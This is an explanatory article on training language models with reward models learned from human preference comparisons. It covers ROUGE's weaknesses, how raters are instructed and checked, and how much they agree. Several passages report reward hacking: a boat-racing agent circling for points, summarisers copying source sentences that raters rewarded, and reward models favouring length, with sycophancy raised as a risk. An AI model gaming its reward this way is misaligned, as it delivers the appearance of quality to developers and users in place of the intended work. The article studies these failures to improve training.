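# Reward functions learned from human preference comparisons for open-ended text

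## Why open-ended text has no ready-made reward

Reward learning from human preferences trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, a neural network learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers extended the method from simulated robots and video games to text around 2019, and by 2022 OpenAI was applying it to almost every kind of written request. The method exists because nobody has a formula for a good summary or good advice, and the formulas people tried first measured something other than quality.

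### Language models, policies and rewards

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To generate a passage, it repeatedly draws a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text. Training on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code makes a model good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering a request. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) shows a large model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

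Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Each action is followed by a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching its heater on and off at random. It gets more reward for heating a cold room and for leaving the heater off in a warm one, and after many rounds it learns to do both.

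When the learner is a language model, the model is the policy. The situation is a prompt p, the whole output s counts as one action, and the model receives a single reward at the end. This reward, R(s; p), measures how good output s is for prompt p. The goal of training is to find a policy whose outputs have the highest average R across the prompts.

Some tasks have a ready-made R. A sum has one right answer, a game has a score, and code either passes its unit tests (small programs that run it on known inputs and check the results) or fails them. But even a ready-made reward can fail to capture what the designer wants. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent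 circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Post summarisation lacks even a flawed number of this kind. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who is about to cycle to the beach on his first ever date and wants tips. His own summary says that he is terrified and mentions a past three-year relationship. One model's summary leaves out both but says that he met the girl a few days ago, while another model's mentions the cycling and his nerves. All three are acceptable, as many others would be, so there is no single stored answer for a program to compare them with.

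Most of what people ask of a language model is open-ended. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted a set of prompts customers had submitted to OpenAI's models. Free generation of text made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%. The categories where responses could most clearly be checked against a stored answer (classification, extracting information, and questions about a supplied text) together made up 8%.

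### Likelihood and word overlap

One existing candidate for R is the likelihood of human-written text. In supervised fine-tuning, practitioners train the model to give high probability to summaries that people wrote. The loss at each word is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word the person wrote. If the person wrote "Ann left Bob" and the model gave "left" a probability of 0.5 after "Ann", the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss is the same whether the other half of the probability is on "dumped", which would have been fine, or on "married", which would have been false.

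Stiennon and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood training does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from minor ones, such as choosing a different synonym. They also argue that it pushes the model to imitate every human example, including the careless ones. Finally, the model learns by continuing text written by people, but in use it must continue its own text, and this mismatch can lower quality.

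Likelihood is also a poor score for finished outputs. On pairs of summaries from the models that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human feedback, the supervised model's likelihood predicted which summary human raters preferred at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. A larger supervised model did not reliably help.

The other long-standing candidate compares the output with a reference, meaning a summary that a person wrote for the same text. ROUGE, for years the usual reward in this line of research, counts how many of the reference's words or word sequences turn up in the output. In its simplest version, ROUGE-1, the unit is the single word:

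ROUGE-1 = (words of the reference that also appear in the output) ÷ (words in the reference)

A word that occurs twice in the reference counts twice only if the output has it twice. Researchers often combine this share with its mirror image, the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. Take "Ann left Bob" as the reference:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | True? |
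|---|---|---|---|
| Bob left Ann | 3/3 | 0/2 | No |
| Ann left Rob | 2/3 | 1/2 | No |
| Ann walked out on Bob | 2/3 | 0/2 | Yes |

The summary that reverses the story gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains every word in the reference. Its precision is also perfect, since all of its words appear in the reference. Comparing word pairs instead lowers the reversed summary's score, but a summary that names the wrong man still scores higher than an accurate paraphrase.

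*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic measures with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 scored as good, workers rated only 39% as good. Other overlap measures did about as badly, as did two measures that compared neural-network representations of the texts, and none had a rank correlation above 0.33. ROUGE became popular because it ranks whole summarisation systems fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents. But a reward has to distinguish between summaries of the same document, which ROUGE does poorly.

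ROUGE also gets weaker as the summaries improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with raters about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, and about 50% on pairs from their better, feedback-trained model. Raters do not always agree with one another, so 100% is not a realistic target, but 50% is no better than chance. They then optimised ROUGE directly by drawing many summaries for each post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality, as judged by raters, peaked early and at a much lower level than when the same procedure used a reward learned from human choices. A measure like ROUGE can help weed out bad summaries, but it provides no useful training signal once the summaries are decent.

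### From backflips to instructions

The alternative came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agents on it. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed. The best-known demonstration was a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

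Two groups brought learned rewards to summarisation in 2019. Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward to their 2,500 rated summaries, and people rated systems trained on it higher than systems trained on ROUGE. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). After training on 5,000 human choices, the model continued stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style well enough that raters preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, for a reason explained below.

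Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same team, tried summaries again in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two outputs and say which is better. Each such choice is a comparison.
2. A neural network called the reward model learns to give the preferred output of each pair the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption dating from 1952, links scores to choices.
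3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The researchers can then collect new comparisons on the new model's outputs and repeat the process. People are too slow to rate every output, so the reward model rates the ones they don't. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy generated two million outputs during training, and the researchers had at most 60,000 human labels.

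The main result of 2020 came from comparing models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries that users had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to these human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the training objective had limited the models more than their size had. However, the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their preference rates against the references fell by about five percentage points, though a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time. The feedback-trained models also received more human effort. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford to put the same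 effort into high-quality written examples for the supervised model. The human references were also written by Reddit users rather than professionals.

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same three steps to general instructions, with 40 contractors writing examples and ranking outputs. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The models still made up facts and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

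### Intended quality, judgement and score

"Quality" can mean three things in this work. Intended quality is what the designers want, which for Stiennon and colleagues was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. Judgement is what raters say when they compare two outputs. The score is the number r_θ(s; p) that the reward model, with parameters θ, computes. It is used in place of R(s; p), which nobody could write down.

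Training optimizes only the score. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text natural. Their instructions had told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in natural language.

Raters' judgements can differ widely from the quality they are meant to measure, and the same experiments contain the clearest case. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Yet the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Its main skill was skipping greetings and other preamble.

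The raters' preference for copying is partly defensible, because their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, against 8 of 30 from the supervised model. But raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source, pasted in unchanged, to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that the raters had not been evaluating the kind of quality they wanted, and suspected that some checked for copying because it was quick. A reward model that predicted those raters' choices perfectly would also have rewarded copying.

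The learned score can differ from human judgement because it only predicts that judgement. It does well on the kind of error that ROUGE-1 cannot detect. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in changing "Ann left Bob" to "Bob left Ann", their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But the model also favoured longer summaries more than the raters did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Optimising text against the score can make such errors larger, until the score rises while raters like the text less.

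The two gaps need different remedies. More comparisons and a larger network can bring the score closer to the raters' judgements, but judgements that miss the intention call for better instructions and closer checks on the raters' work. A high win rate among raters doesn't rule out this second gap, because the raters who produced it may share the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues call evaluation by the same pool of people "perilous" for this reason. Whose intention it is also matters. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and they don't claim that it fits "human values" in general.

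### Where a check can supply the reward

Developers have since shifted much of their effort back to tasks with outputs that can be checked. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by testing the output, without a reward model. Lambert traces the name to Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, and the popularity of the approach to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games as areas where the approach works.

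According to the same guide, the key advantage of a check is that it has no reward-model error. The remaining way to fail is for an incorrect answer to pass, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This is a significant problem because a check, though it leaves no judgement to predict, can still miss what the designers meant, as the points in the boat race did.

Good checks are also hard to write. *UI-Mate* (2026) extends verifiable rewards to tasks in a computer's graphical interface, where a program inspects the machine's state after the task. Every such program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference version of the finished state. This rules out checks that always pass or never pass, but a program can meet both conditions and still test for one particular solution rather than for what the instruction requires. The system therefore stress-tests and repairs the checks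 in a separate stage.

Open-ended text is hard to reward with automatic checks. Some researchers have trained verifier models to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference answer, but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that those experiments used answers of around ten words. It also mentions recent work that rewards longer outputs for their overlap with a reference, using BLEU, a machine translation metric related to ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues also tested BLEU and found a rank correlation with human ratings of about 0.3. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the choice. Somebody or something still has to decide which option is right, and for a poem or an explanation that takes judgement. The paper describes reward models trained on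 human preferences as the dominant approach where no explicit verifier exists, one that scales to open-ended tasks but lacks the reliability of a check.

Many requests have some requirements that code can check and others that it can't. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only. A few lines of code can check the case, but no code can check whether the description is good. Developers divide training in the same way. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1 used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests.

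## How comparisons are collected from people

Current methods for collecting comparisons were strongly influenced by a failure in 2019, when raters rewarded copied sentences and the researchers didn't notice while the model was training. Ziegler and colleagues had written only a few lines of instructions for Reddit posts. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information not in the post. They also supplied about 100 example comparisons.

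Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran the rating and most of the quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected test questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. But the expected answers came mostly from the trusted raters, so a freelancer who used the same shortcut as that group would have passed. The test questions also used outputs from the original model, so they began to look different from the real questions as training changed the model. New labels went into training almost immediately, so the reward model could have learned from a poor rater's answers before Scale identified that rater.

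Stiennon and colleagues changed the arrangement in 2020. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches, which left time to check the work, and they dealt with the raters directly. They used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

### Writing down what "better" means

Before writing instructions, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and talked through the disagreements. The instructions gave raters six criteria, generally with the weightier ones first:

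1. **Essence:** the summary represents the post well.
2. **Clarity:** a reader can easily follow it.
3. **Accuracy:** its information matches the post.
4. **Purpose:** it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. **Concision:** it is short and to the point.
6. **Style:** it is written in the manner of the post.

The researchers gave raters no formula for trading one criterion against another, and told them they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. For news articles, the researchers kept the same criteria but asked raters to care less about smooth sentences, because the human-written references had started out as bullet points. They also asked raters to care less about matching the article's purpose.

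One pair of summaries, which the researchers picked at random from their data, is for a post about flea control by a vet's assistant. The assistant has tried most of the usual products, and only Comfortis works. The assistant's dogs have used it for about a year without trouble, but after reading of severe reactions in other dogs, the assistant asks how dangerous it is and what other owners use. Baths with dish soap kill the fleas but don't stop new ones arriving, so the assistant wants something that lasts.

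The same feedback-trained model wrote both summaries. In summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the poster wants a lasting treatment that won't hurt the dogs. At the end, the poster asks who has experience with "the listed products". In summary B, nothing has worked, the poster wants something that lasts, and Comfortis is not a long-term solution. At the end, the poster asks for experience with flea control or information about Comfortis.

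Summary A is better on essence because it keeps the worry about harming the dogs, which B leaves out. But A is less accurate, since it says the fleas resist the one product that still works. B is also imprecise, because the poster complains that nothing has worked but then names Comfortis as the exception, whose safety they worry about. A's ending is less clear, because it refers to a list of products that someone reading only the summary can't see. B is closer to the poster's purpose because it asks about Comfortis by name. Both summaries are 33 words long, so they are equally concise. A careful rater could pick A if they gave most weight to essence, or B if they couldn't overlook A's false claim about Comfortis. Stiennon and colleagues don't report which one raters chose.

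It is harder to decide which qualities raters should put first when the prompts can be about anything. When OpenAI collected comparisons to train InstructGPT's reward model, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers really cared about. The evaluation instructions still allowed raters to favour the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

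### Choosing which outputs to pair

The two outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so researchers choose the prompts first. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from Reddit forums that a general reader could understand. They also required the posts' original summaries to be 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on raters' choices.

In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", the researchers had no systematic plan for pairing summaries and chose what seemed best at the time. The summaries came from people, supervised models, models already trained on feedback, and best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. By their published counts, about 44% of the comparisons included a human-written summary, and about 41% were between two summaries from the same model. They trained their first reward model on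 about 10,800 comparisons and each later one on all the comparisons collected by then.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes matters because a reward model is most reliable on text that resembles its training data. If the starting model rarely invents quotations, raters have few chances to penalise invented ones, and the reward model learns little about them. The policy may later start inventing quotations that happen to score well, and the old comparisons would not correct this. Raters can penalise these quotations when they compare the current policy's outputs.

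Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels by training two summarisation models on 60,000 labels each. For one model, they kept collecting labels on its outputs as it trained, and for the other, they collected all the labels on the original model's outputs. Raters preferred the first model's summaries about two times in three, and the second model's summaries were often inaccurate. The two methods did about equally well at continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style, which the researchers suggest is because the style tasks needed very little data. The size of the first method's advantage is uncertain because training runs varied considerably and were expensive to repeat with human raters.

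Continuous collection made the software hard to build and debug, since a fault in any part stopped the whole process. The researchers recommended batches as a compromise, which Stiennon and colleagues adopted. Batches are still common; Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through 14 stages of data collection. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes collecting comparisons on outputs from the model being trained, or a closely related one, as a working assumption of the field, although the evidence for it is not well documented. The drawback is that two outputs from the same well-trained model are often very similar, and raters agree least on such pairs.

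### Showing the outputs and recording the choice

Stiennon and colleagues had raters read the summaries first and write down what they took each one to mean. Raters then read the post and compared the summaries. Someone who has already read the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing them. In the flea example, such a reader might not notice that "the listed products" is puzzling without the post.

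Comparisons avoid several problems that arise when people score each output. An early version of the work by Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10. Two good raters could rank outputs in much the same order but give the same output a 6 and an 8. If many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing outputs. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers, even though scores would seem to give more information.

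A comparison discards information about how good each output is. Two outputs that a rater would score 9 and 2 out of 10 produce the same record as two that would score 9 and 8, or 2 and 1. Lambert notes that the preferred output is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A model can still learn from such a pair, but the record does not show that both outputs failed.

A win rate does not show how often summaries are excellent, so Stiennon and colleagues used scores as well as comparisons to evaluate their finished models. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with written descriptions of what 1, 4 and 7 meant. A summary containing any statement that was not in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Summaries from the largest feedback-trained model received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared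 with 23% for the human-written references.

Other formats keep different parts of the rater's opinion:

| Format | What the rater records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which of two outputs is better | The size of the difference, and whether either output is good |
| Choice with a tie | Which is better, or that they are about equal | The size of any difference, and whether either output is good |
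| Graded scale | Which is better, and how strongly or confidently | Whether either output is good |
| Ranking | The order of several outputs | The size of the gaps, and whether any output is good |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one output is acceptable | How it compares with an alternative |

Graded scales vary in length and in what they measure. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so the rater has to favor one side. Every pair then gets a label, but some of those labels will be nearly random. The nine-point scale that Stiennon and colleagues used recorded how confident the rater was that one summary was better. This is different from how much better the summary is, since a rater can be certain that one summary is slightly better.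 According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

Rankings make better use of raters' reading time. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so raters produce many comparisons from reading a prompt once. These comparisons are not independent, though, so the researchers had to keep each prompt's pairs together in training to avoid overfitting. Raters also scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs when training the reward model.

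A thumbs up or down is the easiest answer to collect, because the user has only one output to judge. It can also record that an output is bad, which a comparison can't. But without a second output for the same prompt, a developer needs a training method designed for single labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking for other kinds of feedback, such as a correction to a summary or a description of what is wrong with it. Two raters may disagree about which fault in a summary is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

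### Checking the raters

Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour, so raters did not earn more by working faster. New raters began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

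Checks on raters continued after their training. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool that other raters also answered, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. Raters could discuss difficult pairs in a chat room, come to office hours or talk to a researcher by video. The researchers sometimes did the task themselves as a further check, and they fired the lowest-performing raters.

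Outside the shared pool, most comparisons had only one rater. A majority vote among three raters would have been more reliable, but it would have taken three times as much labour per pair, and the researchers preferred to collect more pairs.

Standards can also drift as raters gain experience and new people join. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and the human-written references in most batches. Both sources stayed the same, so a change in how often raters preferred one of them would suggest that the raters had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against a general shift in standards, though some changes could have cancelled out, such as raters giving more weight to accuracy and less to style.

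The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of raters' time, an average of nearly two minutes or more per comparison. Comparisons that raters marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help. The training and feedback may already have dealt with the worst work, so labels from unsupervised raters might still need filtering.

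OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT because the prompts could be about sensitive subjects. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. This process selects for agreement with the researchers as well as alertness to harm.

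### Lighter instructions for crowdworkers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

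The researchers chose crowdworkers by how well they wrote. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers read their conversations, looking for sophistication and variety. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of replies, and writing was easier to check than judgement. They did not select anyone for agreement with the researchers, and the agreement they measured later was poor compared with the OpenAI projects.

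The lighter approach made it easy to collect a lot of data. The first two parts of the dataset had 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. The researchers then updated the models in the interface about once a week for five weeks, which added 22,000 more for helpfulness. But crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. They could have tested a link in a few seconds, so this preference, like the one for copying, shows a gap between the workers' judgements and the quality the researchers intended.

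Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly crowdworkers preferred one reply over another. The researchers left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping. The tasks, scales and raters were different, so neither result can be assumed to hold for the other project.

In the harmfulness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad replies and chose the more harmful of two, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore had many examples of conversations getting worse and few of a model improving one. The researchers thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better reply instead.

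### Buying comparisons and collecting them from users

Most developers now buy comparisons from specialist companies. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. The buyer and the company first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer throws out more data from these than from later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the contract continues anyway, and the buyer may have to keep paying for comparisons between outputs from a model it doesn't trust.

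Good raters are scarce, so the companies that supply them favour large customers and well-known names. Buyers have to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that some suppliers did not deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a finished model. This is one practitioner's account of a private market, but few others have described it publicly.

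Product users are a cheaper source of comparisons than hired raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, which may be on subjects that hired raters don't know. But users have no particular reason to be careful, and the usual checks don't work on them because a company can't choose what they ask or require them to judge the same pair of replies twice.

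Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other, and looking at how often each user picks the stronger model's reply. Let p be the share of people who would prefer that reply, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Then:

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a user with attentiveness η = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates η from each user's history, and the company trains only on the attentive users' choices. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

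The method depends on knowing p. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with p = 0.6, or barely attentive with p = 1, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Cai and Li suggest that experts estimate the average p from a few dozen comparisons. Their main analysis assumes that this average is the same for every user. Someone who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and the filter would remove a real preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails.

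It is also unclear whether the person who asked a question should judge the replies. Lambert suggests that this may encourage sycophancy, because people may prefer replies that agree with them. A second person could judge instead, but this is impractical in a live conversation, which can't continue until somebody has chosen a reply.

Outsiders can check very little of this work. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference from 2025. Contracts with data companies often restrict what a buyer may release, and laboratories rarely publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT in 2022, but the file later disappeared, and Lambert recovered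 a copy and put it online. Many new teams avoid human data altogether and use either comparisons made by AI models or reward models that others have trained. The balance between human and AI comparisons is not public for the latest models.

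## How consistent the judgements are, and what disagreement means

Most comparisons have only one rater, so a reward model usually learns from one person's choice on one occasion. Researchers can check that choice by showing the same pair to a second rater, or to the same rater again later. The first check gives the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which the two raters pick the same output. The second measures test-retest consistency. Random guessing would give 50% on both measures.

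### How often judges agree

When Stiennon and colleagues compared raters with researchers, they looked only at which summary each judge picked and ignored how confident the judge was. They also left out pairs where either judge had no preference, which probably raised the agreement rates a little.

In the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. The comparison between raters and researchers used pairs of summaries from one supervised model, because researchers had judged more of these pairs than of any other kind. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of them (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (standard error 4 points). The difference is too small to show that raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the similar rates suggest that a trained rater could replace a researcher about as well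 as another researcher could.

Agreement varied a lot with the pair and the judge. The least proficient raters agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled with a lot of randomness from the same feedback-trained model, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the human-written reference. Both rater skill and pair difficulty differed between these two cases, but agreement among researchers alone also rose from about 65% to about 80% across the same two kinds of pair, so difficulty probably explains much of the range. Researchers who had discussed the pairs with each other agreed about 95% of the time.

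OpenAI got similar rates when the prompts could be about anything. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Raters in a separate group, whose labels they did not use for training, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which is unsurprising given Anthropic's less detailed instructions.

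Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, asked three PhD students to judge 300 pairs of replies in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, even though the option to call a tie gave them more ways to disagree. However, the two replies in a pair always came from different language models, drawn from a pool that ranged from very small to very large. Many of the pairs may therefore have been easier to judge than two summaries from one well-trained model.

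People might be expected to agree more about facts than about taste. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this on pairs that people had already labelled for training reward models. They divided the pairs into objective and subjective ones, labelled them again by several methods, and counted how often the new labels matched the old:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
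|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People relabelling without search engines or language models agreed with the original labels only five points more often on objective pairs than on subjective ones. Part of the reason is that the original labellers could use both tools, and had to search when a reply made factual claims. Someone relabelling from memory will miss errors that the first labeller found by looking them up. Adding language models to human work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs, as we would expect if the models mainly help with checking.

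The rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for ordinary data, because the annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide. The last row may also overstate how well the method works, because the examples came from the same collection of human labels that the new labels had to match.

### What 72% agreement implies

A reward model could be more than 72% accurate even though two judges agree on only 72% of comparisons. When two judges disagree, either of them could be the unusual one, so a single judge is right more often than two judges agree.

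Suppose that every pair has a majority choice, meaning the output that most raters would pick if many of them judged it. Suppose also that each judge picks it with the same probability q on every pair, independently of the other judges. Two judges then agree if both pick the majority choice or if both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If raters err independently and at the same rate, 72% agreement between them implies that each picks the majority choice with probability q ≈ 0.83. About one label in six would then differ from the majority choice, or roughly 11,000 of the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. A perfect predictor of the majority choice would match single labels 83% of the time, more often than raters match each other, because the predictor makes no errors of its own.

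The same assumption predicts how much a vote would help. At least two of three raters pick the majority choice with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.925

A researcher with the same q would agree with the three raters' vote about 78% of the time:

0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 ≈ 0.78

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on the pairs that enough raters had judged, the vote of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The simple model fits these results well.

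But some pairs are clearly harder than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs from the same dataset, each judged by 22 raters. The raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post by someone planning a US road trip, who couldn't decide between revisiting childhood places and seeing new ones. In the other pair, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post by someone dating a married man who still lived with his wife.

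Differences in difficulty can lower the accuracy that a perfect predictor would reach, even if overall agreement stays at 72%. On a toss-up, no predictor can match single labels more than half the time. The table shows three mixtures of pairs that all give 72% agreement:

| Mixture of pairs | Perfect predictor matches a single label | Vote of three matches a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (q = 0.83) | 83% | 78% |
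| 20% unanimous, 10% toss-ups, the rest with q = 0.79 | 80% | 76% |
| 44% unanimous, 56% toss-ups | 72% | 72% |

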